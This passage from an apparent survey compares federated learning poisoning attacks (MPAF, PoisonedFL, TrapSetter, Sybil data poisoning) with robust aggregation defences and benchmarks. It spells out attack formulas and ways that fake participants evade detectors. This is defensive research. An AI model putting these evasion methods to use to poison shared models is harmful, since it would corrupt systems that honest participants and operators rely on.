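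Part of the reason is that attackers who make up a tenth of all participants can still be half of an honest participant's neighbours. Label flipping also produces updates of ordinary size. When honest participants hold very different data, the robust rules may lose more accuracy by discarding honest updates than they gain by discarding poisoned ones. Peng and colleagues prove that the weighted mean can be the better choice under these conditions, but only for attackers who corrupt labels and otherwise follow the protocol. SybilWall's tests combined label flipping with very heterogeneous data on only one type of network, so its ranking against FedAvg could also depend on the type of network.

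### More attackers, more tactics

Most later comparisons leave SybilWall out. *Beyond Passive Aggregation* (2026), for example, compares its own defence with Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean and two other rules, and limits malicious participants to fewer than half of each defending participant's neighbours. Two other studies from 2026 each vary one aspect of the attack much more widely than Werthenbach and Pouwelse did.

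*Trust-Aware Topology Learning for Dynamic Decentralized Federated Learning under Adversaries* (2026) introduces DMTT, in which each participant tests its neighbours' models on its own data, rejects models with unusually large weights and checks whether neighbours lie about their links. The experiments used 100 moving participants and three seeds, and varied the share of malicious participants from 10% to 80%. In every experiment, the attackers added heavy random noise to their models and made false claims about their neighbours.

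The study compares each rule with participants who train alone, a sensible minimum for a network without a server. On a smartphone dataset for recognising activities such as walking and sitting, training alone reached about 92% accuracy. DMTT reached 96% with 10% attackers, 94% with 30%, 88% with 50% and 86% with 70%. The paper says that DMTT always matches or exceeds training alone, but on this dataset it did worse with 50% and 70% attackers.

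The other rules were less steady. BALANCE's accuracy fell from 54% when 40% of nodes were malicious to 15% when 60% were. Krum scored between 73% and 82% when 40% to 60% were malicious, but matched solitary training when 80% were. Krum could withstand a malicious majority because randomly noisy models lie far from one another, while honest models stay close together. Coordinated Sybils would submit models that are close together, so Krum would lose this advantage.

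Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury (2026), in *PoCQ*, mainly vary the tactic. In PoCQ, participants commit to an update before anyone reveals theirs. A small committee then checks the size of each layer's change and the update's overall direction against the other updates it holds, and publishes the measurements behind its votes. The comparison includes two other blockchain-based systems, VBFL and LBFL, whose validators use retraining to judge updates. Twenty participants, four of them malicious, classified images of colon tissue from heterogeneous data under five untargeted attacks:

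| Rule | Accuracy without an attack | Lowest accuracy under five attacks |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| Krum | 45.5% | 41.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 76.9% | 67.7% |
| Median | 76.2% | 68.2% |
| LBFL | 71.0% | 70.0% |
| VBFL | 76.9% | 74.5% |
| PoCQ | 77.6% | 76.3% |

PoCQ has the highest worst-case accuracy, and its accuracy varied by only one point across the five attacks. This is stronger evidence of consistency than SybilWall's because it covers more attack tactics and includes figures. But PoCQ's accuracy was steady partly because the attacks were weak. Under the A Little Is Enough attack, PoCQ rejected none of the poisoned updates and still reached 76.7%, while FedAvg reached 77.0% with no defence. PoCQ's lead over VBFL is also small, given that each attack appears to have been run only once.

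Abed and colleagues then raised the number of attackers for two of the five tactics. Against random noise, PoCQ was still 73% accurate with 11 attackers among the 20 participants. Against reversed updates, it was 78% accurate with eight attackers but only 13% accurate with ten, when the committees were rejecting 96% of honest updates. The accuracy of VBFL and LBFL also collapsed with ten attackers.

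They also combined dishonest voting with poisoning. Six participants voted against every update they had to judge, while four others sent poisoned updates designed to look normal. PoCQ removed all six dishonest voters, but it also suspended four honest participants and left all four poisoners in place. Four of the ten participants still active were then poisoners, and accuracy fell to 68%.

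## Tests by attack designers, and the combined rules offered in reply

Defence designers usually test a rule against a list of known attacks, whereas attack designers take a fixed rule and search for the most harmful update it will accept. In the earlier example with honest updates of 0.5, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, Krum ignored two Sybils that sent −1. Sending 0.4 also fails, but sending 0.6 works. A Sybil's score is then 0.10, lower than the best honest update's 0.17, so Krum returns 0.6, well below the honest average of 1. If both Sybils send the same number, the lowest result they can force is 0.5.

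Ramezani-Kebrya, Tabrizian and colleagues (2022), in *MixTailor*, write the search as an optimisation problem. Let $g$ be the server's result when all $n$ participants are honest. An attacker who controls the first $f$ of them looks for updates $g'_1, \dots, g'_f$ that solve

$$\max \lambda \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{AGG}(g'_1, \dots, g'_f, g_{f+1}, \dots, g_n) = -\lambda g$$

where AGG is the aggregation rule. The larger $\lambda$ is, the faster training runs backwards.

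Such a search can refute a claim of consistency but cannot prove it. One attack that ruins the model is enough to refute the claim, at least for the data, settings and Sybil share in the test. If the search fails, the rule may be strong, or the attacker may have searched badly.

### Attacks that use the honest updates

The older optimised attacks assume that the attacker can see what honest participants send. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) compares the main ones, and a supplement to the 2025 conference version gives their settings.

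Some attacks stay within the spread of the honest updates. A Little Is Enough, from 2019, shifts each number in the honest average by a fraction of its standard deviation, 0.74 in Xie and colleagues' tests. If honest values follow a bell curve, 46% of them lie more than 0.74 standard deviations from the average, so a rule that removes outliers will remove many honest values first. Min-Max, which Shejwalkar and Houmansadr published in 2021, moves the poisoned update as far as possible from the honest average while keeping it no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. In *Good Gradients Poison Your Model*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues adapt their perturbations to the boundary of the region in which a defence trusts updates.

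Other attacks reverse the direction of training. In inner product manipulation, each attacker sends the honest average multiplied by $-\epsilon$. With ten honest participants and two attackers, the plain average points opposite to the honest one once $\epsilon$ exceeds 5. According to Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues, a small $\epsilon$ corrupts Krum and a large one corrupts the median, so testing only one value of $\epsilon$ could make either rule look robust when it isn't.

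Fang and co-authors turned the search into a general method in 2020. Their attacker knows the aggregation rule and chooses updates that move its result as far as possible from what it would have been without the attack. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's main attack has the same aim, but it fixes the direction of the change in advance and optimises only the size. An attacker can use their Min-Max attack without knowing the rule.

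All these attackers need honest updates, or honest data from which to estimate them. A newly registered Sybil has neither, so the attacker would have to take over genuine devices. In 2022, Shejwalkar and others argued that this makes large deployments fairly safe, because an attacker could realistically compromise only perhaps 0.01% of millions of phones.

### MPAF

Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, replied that an attacker doesn't need to compromise anyone. Free software can emulate many Android phones on one computer, all under the attacker's full control. In their attack, the attacker knows only the global model that the server sends to each participant, has no honest data or updates, and doesn't know which rule the server uses. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) places this attack at the end of a spectrum of attackers where the adversary needs the least knowledge and ability.

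The attacker picks a useless model $w'$, such as one with random weights, and every Sybil tries to drag the global model $w^t$ towards it:

$$g_i^t = \lambda\,(w' - w^t)$$

By default, $\lambda$ is a million, which makes the updates very large. Cao and Gong tested 100 Sybils alongside 1,000 honest participants, so Sybils made up 9% of the total, and they also varied the number of Sybils. Just ten Sybils reduced the accuracy of plain averaging to that of random guessing on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and Purchase, a dataset of shopping records in 100 classes.

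On Purchase, MPAF reduced the trimmed mean's accuracy by 32% with 100 Sybils and by 49% with 250, although the trimmed mean should cope well with enormous values and the server was given the number of Sybils. Simpler attacks that sent random noise, or the reverse of the model's last change, reduced accuracy by at most 4% with 100 Sybils. MPAF also significantly reduced accuracy under the median.

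The trimmed mean fails because it discards as many honest values at one end as Sybil values at the other. The resulting bias is small in one round, but MPAF pulls towards the same model in every round, so the bias accumulates.

Cao and Gong then shortened all long updates before applying the trimmed mean. On Fashion-MNIST, the best accuracy was 85% without an attack and 68% with one. A stricter length limit reduced the attack's effect further, but it also shortened honest updates and made the model less accurate without an attack.

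### PoisonedFL

MPAF pulls the global model towards a fixed model, but the direction of the pull changes as the global model moves. Xie and colleagues measured how often the numbers in a Sybil's update changed sign from one round to the next. Under MPAF, more than 35% of them changed sign in every round, and each change can undo some of the previous round's damage.

The PoisonedFL attack picks a random direction, up or down, for each of the model's weights at the start of training and keeps it throughout. Suppose a defence lets the Sybils move a weight by only 0.01 per round. If we ignore honest participants' updates, the Sybils move the weight by 60 over 6,000 rounds when the direction never changes, but typically by only about 0.8 when the direction is random each round.

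The attacker knows nothing about the defence that the Sybils must get past. It estimates the usual sizes of honest updates from the last change in the global model and has the Sybils imitate them. Every round, it also checks how many of the model's numbers have moved in the intended direction, up or down, over the last 50 rounds. About half would do so by chance. In a model with a million numbers, about 501,200 matches are enough to show at the 1% significance level that the attack is getting through. If there are fewer, the attacker makes the Sybils' updates smaller.

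Xie and colleagues tested 240 Sybils against 1,200 honest participants, a Sybil share of 17%, with a tenth of all participants taking part in each round. Besides familiar rules, the tests covered four other defences:

- Norm Bound shortens long updates and averages them.
- FLAME groups participants by the similarity of their models and removes suspicious groups.
- FLCert splits participants into ten groups, trains a model for each and lets the models vote.
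- FLDetector looks for participants whose updates are inconsistent over time, removes them and retrains.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, converted from the error rates in the paper.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, MPAF | CIFAR-10, PoisonedFL | Purchase, no attack | Purchase, MPAF | Purchase, PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 66 | 10 | 10 | 91 | 1 | 1 |
| Multi-Krum | 65 | 65 | 10 | 89 | 88 | 26 |
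| Median | 66 | 39 | 10 | 83 | 63 | 30 |
| Trimmed mean | 65 | 32 | 10 | 92 | 65 | 46 |
| Norm Bound | 65 | 10 | 10 | 92 | 74 | 29 |
| FLTrust | 65 | 66 | 11 | 79 | 77 | 33 |
| FLAME | 62 | 63 | 20 | 88 | 88 | 72 |
| FLCert | 62 | 38 | 10 | 82 | 65 | 56 |
| FLDetector | 66 | 66 | 10 | 83 | 83 | 1 |

FLAME came closest to withstanding the attack, losing 16 percentage points of accuracy on Purchase. But its accuracy fell to 20% on CIFAR-10 and to 11% on MNIST. Multi-Krum ended at 25% on MNIST, and every other defence ended below 14%. With 60 Sybils instead of 240, only Multi-Krum and FLAME withstood the attack on CIFAR-10.

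FLAME's results on MNIST show that a failed attack proves little. Xie and colleagues also ran seven older attacks, five of which had access to every honest update. FLAME's lowest accuracy under those seven was 96%, so a tester who ran only them would have had good reason to recommend it.

FLTrust had withstood 60% malicious participants in its designers' test on digits, but PoisonedFL reduced its accuracy on digits from 97% to 11% with a Sybil share of 17%, although the server again had 100 clean examples. According to the 2025 supplement, FLTrust failed on Purchase because the Sybils' average trust score was 0.008, slightly higher than the honest participants' 0.007. On the same dataset, about a third of the poisoned updates got past Multi-Krum and 44% got past FLAME.

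FLDetector failed for a different reason. PoisonedFL's Sybils are extremely consistent from round to round, so it classified them all as honest.

On CIFAR-10, the attack reduced models to random guessing whether honest participants had similar or very different data. The training runs were long, at 6,000 rounds on MNIST and 10,000 on CIFAR-10, and the attack's steady push would have less time to add up in a shorter run. Xie and colleagues concede that an attack by fake participants is harder in a consortium of banks or hospitals, which usually verifies its members.

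### Defences built to catch PoisonedFL

In the basic attack, all the Sybils send the same update in a given round. FoolsGold looks for this kind of similarity, but the test did not include it. Xie and colleagues did try a related defence, in which the server knew the number of Sybils. It measured how close each participant's updates were to their nearest neighbours over 20 rounds and removed the group whose updates were most alike.

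This caught the original Sybils. The attackers then added random noise to each Sybil's update. The noise was different for each Sybil and 1.2 times as large as the update. Detection failed, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 10%.

FoolsGold might do better against the noisy version, because new noise in each round would largely cancel out in the Sybils' histories. After 20 rounds of otherwise constant updates, two Sybils would have a cosine similarity of about 0.93, and FoolsGold would probably remove them. If each Sybil kept the same noise throughout, the similarity would stay at about 0.41. FoolsGold's formula would then give each Sybil roughly 86% of full weight, assuming dissimilar honest participants. These estimates are calculated from the two formulas and would need to be confirmed by experiment.

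Xie and colleagues also designed a check for participants whose signs hardly ever change. The Sybils evaded it by flipping about 8% of their signs at random in each round and making the flipped numbers tiny, which barely weakened the attack. A third defence scaled down the total change to the model at the end of training. This helped somewhat, but error stayed high because the model had still moved in a random direction.

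### Sybils that train on altered images

MPAF and PoisonedFL are untargeted. *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a targeted attack, meant to make the model classify 1s as 7s without losing much accuracy on other digits. The attacker knows more than in the other two attacks, because it controls 20 of the 50 genuine participants and can use their data. Each of the 20 creates five Sybils, so the attacker controls 120 of the 150 accounts.

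The attacker first trains a target model to make the desired error, using the compromised participants' data with the 1s relabelled as 7s. The attacker then alters the pixels in images of 7s until ordinary training on them would move the global model towards the target. The Sybils train on these images. Each compromised participant prepares only 32 images, so supplying the Sybils takes little work.

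The attack took place in the last 50 rounds. With highly heterogeneous data, its success rate was 92% on MNIST, 80% on Fashion-MNIST and 64% on CIFAR-10. A rival method's success rate was 12 points higher on Fashion-MNIST and 34 points higher on CIFAR-10, but it harmed the model's other answers much more. Adding more Sybils per compromised participant raised the attack's success rate and modestly reduced accuracy on the other classes.

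Zhu and colleagues tested only plain averaging, which an attacker with 80% of the accounts can be expected to defeat. The experiment shows that the altered images work as poison, but not that they would get past a defence. Sybils that share one compromised participant's images are what Fung and colleagues call clones, the case FoolsGold handles best.

### Trying several rules in each round

If every rule can be defeated by some attack, a server might do better by combining several rules. Combining FoolsGold with Multi-Krum worked against the mixture of attacks its designers tried. But MPAF succeeded against length limits combined with the trimmed mean, so using two rules is not always enough.

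*Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents two hybrid defences for a server that doesn't know the attackers' tactics or number. Hybrid-R needs a small reference dataset, with 100 examples in the main tests. In every round, it applies each rule in its pool and keeps the resulting model with the lowest error on that dataset. Hybrid-NR uses no reference data. It treats the rules' results as if they were participants' updates and passes them to a final rule called FreqFed, which filters out rapid variation, groups what remains and averages the largest group.

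In the tests, 30 participants trained models for 100 rounds on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of human movements recorded by smartphones. Attackers made up 10% to 50% of participants. Yue and colleagues define an attack's impact as the difference between test accuracy with the attack and without it.

No rule, hybrids included, was best against every attack, but the hybrids avoided the collapses that affected the others. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the attacks' average impact on the hybrids stayed well below 10 points even when 30% to 50% of participants were malicious, though individual attacks may have had a larger impact.

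Yue and colleagues also mixed tactics. In one test, half the attackers used inner product manipulation and the other half tried to plant a backdoor with a method called Neurotoxin. FreqFed withstood each attack separately but failed against both together, because its clustering step broke down. The hybrids withstood the combination and also did well when the attackers switched tactics between rounds. Mixing didn't always help the attackers. BALANCE lost more than 40 points to Neurotoxin alone but less than 40 when half the attackers used something else.

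The hybrids take more time. On CIFAR-10, aggregation took 1.33 seconds with Hybrid-R and 1.57 with Hybrid-NR, compared with 0.30 with Krum, although a server could reduce the time by running the rules in parallel. A pool that contains Krum or the trimmed mean also needs an estimate of the number of attackers, even if the hybrid is meant to work without one.

Hybrid-R is also vulnerable to backdoors. It selects a rule by its error on clean examples, which cannot distinguish a rule that stopped the backdoor from one that let it through.

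### TrapSetter

Yue and colleagues then attacked their own defence. Their TrapSetter attack starts by estimating where honest training would take the model next. It searches around that point along two directions, one opposite to honest progress and one random, for the model with the lowest accuracy. The attackers then send updates that would move a plain average to that model, varying their size so that the updates don't all look alike.

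Against Hybrid-R, TrapSetter had 5 to 15 points more impact than the other attacks when more than 30% of participants were malicious. The difference could be slightly larger against Hybrid-NR. TrapSetter also did more damage on harder tasks, and the most on CIFAR-10. A larger reference dataset reduced the damage but didn't change which attacks were most effective.

TrapSetter's attackers need data to test candidate models, and Yue and colleagues assume that the attackers can see all participants' data. Sybils that have only the global model could not run the attack in this form. The hybrids were never tested against PoisonedFL, which needs no data. Hybrid-R compares the rules only with one another, so if they all let through a small push in the same direction, it will keep the least bad result and the model will still drift.

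### Choosing a rule at random

Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues designed MixTailor, a defence that draws one aggregation rule at random from a pool in each round. The attacker may know every rule in the pool but has to send its updates before the server draws one, so an update tailored to Krum is wasted if the server picks the median.

The proof depends on how many rules a single attack can defeat. Let $M$ be the number of rules in the pool and $q$ the number that the attack defeats. Every remaining rule must still improve the model on average, by at least $\beta$ on a suitable scale, while a defeated rule does at most $\lambda L$ of damage on the same scale. Here $\lambda$ is the greatest length of a defeated rule's average result, and $L$ limits how steep the loss can be. Helpful draws outweigh harmful ones if $(M-q)\beta > q\lambda L$, which gives the paper's condition:

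$$\frac{M}{q} > 1 + \frac{\lambda L}{\beta}$$

If a defeated rule can do no more harm than the weakest working rule does good, the pool can tolerate the failure of fewer than half its rules, or at most 31 of 64. If a defeated rule can do nine times that much harm, a pool of 64 can tolerate at most six failures. The server also needs an honest majority and an upper limit on the number of attackers.

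Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues used 64 rules, but these were 16 variants each of the median, Krum, the geometric median and Bulyan, a rule that selects updates and then combines them. An attack that works on one variant may well work on the other 15, and one that defeats two of the four types defeats half the pool. The argument for MixTailor is that different rules have different weaknesses, which is true for inner product manipulation. But PoisonedFL later defeated both the median and Multi-Krum with one method, so a pool of familiar rules may be less diverse than its size suggests.

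In the main experiments, two of 12 participants were malicious. On MNIST, MixTailor came within about one point of an average of only the honest updates, whether $\epsilon$ was 0.1 or 10. A stronger attacker tried four values of $\epsilon$ in each round and used the most harmful one:

| Rule | Accuracy on MNIST |
|---|---|
| Krum | 83–85% |
| Median | 85–87% |
| MixTailor | 91.8–92.6% |
| Average of honest updates only | 97.6–97.7% |

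MixTailor clearly beat the two fixed rules, but its accuracy was about five points lower than that of averaging with no attackers. Under each of the simpler attacks, it did better than the worst rule in its pool and worse than the best.

To save computation, the stronger attacker drew one rule at random from the pool and optimised against that, though the server would usually draw a different one. An attacker with more computing power could do more harm by testing each candidate update on all 64 rules and choosing the one that does the most damage on average. Bulyan doesn't work with four attackers among 12 participants, so Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues had to remove it from the pool when they raised the number of attackers to four. They also state that MixTailor isn't designed to stop backdoors.

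## Benchmarks of many rules against many attacks

People who design a defence or an attack tend to choose tests that suit it. A benchmark reduces this problem by running many rules and attacks in the same code on the same data. FLPoison, the benchmark in *SoK*, covers 15 attacks and 17 defences, including FoolsGold and FLTrust. Combining these with two datasets, two training methods and two levels of heterogeneity gives 2,040 settings.

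### FLPoison's results

The tests used LeNet-5 on MNIST and ResNet-18, a larger image network, on CIFAR-10. Under the training method FedSGD, each participant computes its update from a single batch of examples, while under FedOpt it takes several training steps before sending its update, much as in FedAvg. Of the 15 attacks, eight are untargeted, one is label flipping, and six are backdoor attacks.

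*SoK* reports only each rule's average accuracy over the attacks, so readers cannot work out any rule's worst-case accuracy. The averages for untargeted attacks also seem to include the run without an attack, because they agree with the paper's attack-by-attack figures only if that run counts as a ninth result. An average over nine runs can hide one very low result. For example, FLTrust averaged 88.3% on MNIST with heterogeneous data and FedSGD. If eight of the nine runs had reached 93.7%, the average of all rules without an attack, the ninth could have been as low as 45%.

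The table shows the lowest and highest of each rule's four averages, in per cent, with one average for each combination of training method and heterogeneity. Attack success covers the seven targeted attacks. DnC finds the direction in which the updates differ most and discards those furthest along it.

| Rule | MNIST accuracy, untargeted attacks | CIFAR-10 accuracy, untargeted attacks | MNIST attack success | CIFAR-10 attack success |
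|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 47–75 | 51–64 | 63–91 | 42–72 |
| FLTrust | 88–95 | 69–75 | 14–21 | 45–49 |
| DnC | 66–98 | 52–77 | 39–60 | 10–26 |
| FLAME | 55–94 | 52–75 | 6–40 | 12–21 |
| Median | 52–92 | 61–72 | 21–59 | 52–59 |
| Multi-Krum | 46–70 | 46–74 | 12–55 | 8–9 |
| FoolsGold | 42–85 | – | 22–76 | – |

On MNIST, FLTrust is clearly the most consistent rule. It was the only rule whose accuracy under untargeted attacks stayed within six points of the average attack-free accuracy in all four settings, and the only one for which attack success never rose above 21%. On CIFAR-10, its lowest average accuracy under untargeted attacks was 69%, higher than any other rule's lowest, but targeted attacks against it succeeded nearly half the time.

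Multi-Krum had the lowest attack success on CIFAR-10, but under untargeted attacks on MNIST its accuracy averaged 57% over the four settings, compared with 62% for plain averaging. DnC and FLAME did well when participants had similar data. With heterogeneous data and FedSGD, DnC's accuracy on MNIST fell to 66% and FLAME's to 55%. None of the 17 defences kept its average attack success at or below 20% in every setting on both datasets.

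A low attack success rate sometimes came with low accuracy. On heterogeneous CIFAR-10 data with FedSGD, Multi-Krum held the success rate of targeted attacks to 9%, but its accuracy was 52%, compared with 55% for plain averaging and 66% for FLTrust. *SoK* adds the proportion of attack-free accuracy that a rule keeps to the proportion of targeted examples on which the attack fails. The best possible score is 2, and FLAME and Multi-Krum lead with about 1.75. The separate figures are more useful, because a rule could get that score either by losing no accuracy and letting attacks succeed on a quarter of the targeted examples, or by stopping every attack and losing a quarter of its accuracy.

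FoolsGold did much worse than in its designers' experiments. Under targeted attacks, the kind it is meant to stop, its accuracy on MNIST ranged from 25% to 70%. It has no CIFAR-10 results because the runs ended in errors, which *SoK* attributes to settings that don't adapt to the data. One of the backdoor attacks splits the trigger into pieces and gives each attacker a different one, so the attackers' updates should look less alike than those of Fung and colleagues' Sybils. FoolsGold's one good result was 81% accuracy under untargeted attacks on heterogeneous MNIST data with FedSGD, second only to FLTrust.

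FoolsGold was also slow. In a timing test with LeNet-5, it took 1,634 times as long as plain averaging, while most robust statistical rules took 15 to 53 times as long.

Heterogeneity changed which attacks were dangerous. MinSum, a relative of Min-Max, limits the total distance between a poisoned update and the honest ones. On MNIST with FedOpt, average accuracy over all the defences under MinSum was 91% when participants had similar data and 25% when they didn't. Heterogeneous honest updates lie further apart, so the attacker can place a poisoned update further from them. On CIFAR-10 with FedOpt, MinSum did little damage at either level of heterogeneity, and random noise was one of the most harmful attacks.

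### The share of attackers in FLPoison

The main tests apparently used 24 attackers among 50 participants (48%) with FedSGD and four among 20 (20%) with FedOpt. *SoK* finds that untargeted attacks do more damage under FedSGD and attributes this to its more frequent aggregation, but a larger share of attackers should do more damage under either training method.

A separate test on MNIST varied the share of attackers, with five, ten and 24 among 50 participants. It covered four defences, three untargeted attacks and three backdoors, and averaged the results over both training methods and both levels of heterogeneity. As the number of attackers rose from five to 24, average accuracy under untargeted attacks fell by about 35% for Krum and 20% for FLAME, but by only about 1% for FLTrust and DnC. Against the backdoors, FLTrust and DnC deteriorated most as the number of attackers grew, while FLAME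 had the highest accuracy and the lowest attack success.

The choice between FLTrust and FLAME therefore depends on the attacker's goal, which the server doesn't know in advance.

No setting in the benchmark has a Sybil majority, and the highest share is 24 of 50. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether FoolsGold requires an honest majority, as *SoK* lists, or performs well even with 99% Sybils, as Fung and colleagues had reported. It also doesn't show whether FLTrust can withstand a Sybil majority, as its trusted data should allow.

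*FL-OA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) still describes existing defences as relying on an honest majority or on trusted data held by the server. It proposes that an outside organisation hold the data and audit the updates for the server. The server then doesn't have to collect the data, but the defence still requires a trustworthy party to hold it.

### Worst cases in an earlier comparison

Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023), in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, tested fewer rules but published the result for every rule under every attack, so readers can calculate each rule's worst-case accuracy. They compared eight robust rules under five untargeted attacks, one of them at two strengths. Five of the 20 participants were malicious. The models were a two-layer network for MNIST and a small transformer for CIFAR-10.

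One of the eight rules, ClippedClustering, was their own. It shortens any update longer than the median length so far, sorts the participants into two groups by the direction of their updates, and averages the larger group. The next table gives the lowest accuracy, in per cent, for each of four rules across the six attack runs.

| Data and training method | Krum | Median | Trimmed mean | ClippedClustering |
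|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, similar data, FedSGD | 89 | 89 | 89 | 93 |
| MNIST, similar data, FedAvg | 94 | 96 | 96 | 98 |
| MNIST, heterogeneous data, FedSGD | 52 | 16 | 13 | 10 |
| MNIST, heterogeneous data, FedAvg | 42 | 32 | 56 | 81 |
| CIFAR-10, similar data, FedSGD | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10, similar data, FedAvg | 55 | 65 | 61 | 63 |
| CIFAR-10, heterogeneous data, FedSGD | 10 | 10 | 10 | 17 |
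| CIFAR-10, heterogeneous data, FedAvg | 10 | 17 | 19 | 24 |

All eight rules, including the four left out of the table, fall to 10% accuracy in at least one setting, which is no better than guessing. Attackers made up only a quarter of the participants, well below the theoretical limit of one half.

ClippedClustering had the highest worst-case accuracy in five of the eight settings. On CIFAR-10 with similar data and FedAvg, it averaged 76% over the attacks, compared with 73% for the median rule, but its accuracy fell to 63% under label flipping, while the median rule never fell below 65%. Which of the two ranks higher in this setting therefore depends on whether they are scored by mean or worst-case accuracy, although the two-point gap in worst-case accuracy could easily reverse with different random choices.

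Some rules fail even without attackers. On heterogeneous CIFAR-10 data with FedSGD, Krum and the median reached only 10% accuracy when all 20 participants were honest, while the trimmed mean reached 81%.

Li and colleagues also varied the share of attackers, using FedAvg on CIFAR-10 with participants who held similar data. A single attacker among the 20 participants, using a weak form of inner product manipulation, reduced Krum's accuracy by 10%. The median, the trimmed mean and ClippedClustering tolerated most attacks when there were few attackers. The experiments kept attackers below half of the participants and included every participant in every round, so that attackers could not form a majority by chance.

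They then designed an attack on their own rule. The attackers send updates that point as far as possible from the honest average while staying close enough to the larger group to be averaged with it. With heterogeneous data and FedSGD, training diverged once 15% of participants were malicious. On MNIST, the loss (the error measure that training tries to reduce) rose to the top of the recorded scale, yet the model was still 92% accurate. Accuracy counts only whether the model's top prediction is right, so it doesn't measure the damage to the predicted probabilities.

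### Why the two comparisons disagree

The benchmarks' results differ most for the attack A Little Is Enough. On CIFAR-10 with similar data and FedSGD, Li and colleagues found that it reduced the accuracy of six of their eight rules to between 10% and 26%. In FLPoison, with the same dataset and training method, the defences averaged 74.4% accuracy under the attack and 74.7% without it. *SoK* explains that the standard formula for the attack's strength gave values too small for CIFAR-10. A tester who uses that formula unadjusted could conclude that a rule resists the attack when the attack was too weak.

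Poor tuning can also make a defence look worse. In Li and colleagues' tests on MNIST with similar data and FedSGD, centred clipping and plain averaging differed in accuracy by no more than 0.01 points in five of the seven runs. The clipping limit was probably too loose to clip much. In FLPoison, centred clipping also scored close to plain averaging on MNIST with FedSGD. Neither result is good evidence of how well the rule could perform with a tighter limit.

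The two studies also define "heterogeneous" differently. Both divide each class among the participants at random, with a setting that controls how unequal the shares are. Li and colleagues set it to 0.1, which leaves some participants with no examples of certain classes, while FLPoison uses 0.5, which makes the shares less unequal. The median scored 10% on heterogeneous CIFAR-10 data with FedSGD in Li and colleagues' study, even without an attack, and averaged 61% under attack in FLPoison. The different networks may account for part of that gap.

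On MNIST with similar data and FedSGD, the trimmed mean's worst result in the earlier study was 89%, while its average in FLPoison was 73%. The difference is probably because FLPoison included stronger optimised attacks and apparently had nearly twice the share of attackers in that setting.

The studies broadly agree that robust rules resist untargeted attacks better when participants take several training steps between reports. Li and colleagues measured the angles between honest updates to find out why. With FedAvg, when participants had similar data, honest updates pointed in almost the same direction, so a poisoned update stood out. With FedSGD, many pairs of honest updates pointed in partly opposite directions, even when the data were similar.

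FLTrust's results depend more than any other rule's on which attacks are tested. It leads in FLPoison but did badly against PoisonedFL and in Sun and colleagues' tests. FLPoison leaves out PoisonedFL and MPAF, the two attacks designed for fake participants who have no data. FLTrust's lead therefore shows that it performs consistently against older attacks, most of which require knowledge that a newly registered Sybil wouldn't have.

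### Benchmarks that score the worst case

ByzFL's worst-case score is better suited to comparing consistency. Its library includes versions of A Little Is Enough and inner product manipulation that test a range of strengths in every round and use the most damaging one, which avoids the tuning problem in FLPoison. In the published example, González and colleagues applied the trimmed mean after clipping and nearest neighbour mixing, with ten honest participants, two attackers and very heterogeneous data. The rule did well against the tuned version of A Little Is Enough but poorly against the other two attacks. The paper presents the software and does not rank the rules.

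Other suites cover parts of the problem. Li's later *Blades* (2024) includes an adaptive attack that maximises the distance between the poisoned result and the honest one. *BackFed* (2025), by Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, concentrates on backdoors, for which they say researchers' experimental settings have diverged. A server needs protection against untargeted attacks and backdoors at once, so the best rule in a suite for only one of them may be the wrong choice.

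### How many attackers are realistic

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* that real attackers control far fewer participants than all these tests assume, which could make the tests too pessimistic. Earlier papers on untargeted poisoning had assumed that 20% to 50% of participants were compromised. For Google's phone keyboard, with about a billion installations, 25% would mean 250 million phones. An attacker would have to buy or hijack the phones, avoid malware detection and keep the attack working as the app changed. Someone able to do this could make money more directly, for example by stealing passwords.

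Shejwalkar and colleagues put the practical limit on malicious participants at about 0.1% of the population for attackers who can change only the training data on a device, and 0.01% for those who control the updates. If 50 participants take part in each round and 0.01% of the population is malicious, an attacker is present in about one round in 200.

At those shares, even plain averaging usually worked. Poisoned data on 0.1% of devices reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.6% to 85.1%. Direct control of the updates on 0.01% of devices did more harm, reducing accuracy on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters and digits, from 83.4% to 73.4%. With robust rules, attackers who made up 1% of participants reduced accuracy by less than 1% in most settings. Limiting the length of updates worked about as well as more elaborate rules.

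These estimates exclude Sybils because the paper assumes that a production system already has adequate protection against fake accounts. It argues that a company facing millions of them should fix its identity checks before using federated learning. This is reasonable advice for Google, which can check whether a phone is genuine, but it doesn't help a project that lets anyone join.

Cao and Gong reply that an attacker can emulate phones instead of hijacking them. This changes the cost of an attack as well as the number of participants an attacker can control. *Fake or Compromised?* assumes that access to a hijacked device costs $1 and that only one device in 100 has the target app and its data. An attacker would then have to buy access to 10,000 devices to get 100 with real data, but could create 100 fake participants by installing the app on any 100 devices.

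The paper also tests a hybrid attack. The attacker compromises a few genuine participants, trains an image generator on their data, and gives the generated images to the fakes. The fakes use these images to estimate what honest updates look like and to optimise the poisoned ones. In the tests on CIFAR-10, the server used the median, about 1,000 participants were genuine and attackers made up 20% of the total:

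| Attackers | Assumed cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 251 fake | $251 | 33% |
| 1 compromised, 249 fake | $250 | 13% |
| 5 compromised, 244 fake | $500 | 11% |
| 200 compromised | $20,000 | 11% |

With the help of one compromised participant, the fakes were almost as harmful as 200 compromised participants, at about an eightieth of the cost. That participant had no images from three of the ten classes and only one image of an aeroplane, which the generator more or less copied. With 10% attackers, the median reached 49% accuracy against fakes alone and 33% against compromised participants. The accuracies are the highest each model reached during training, so the final models may have been worse.

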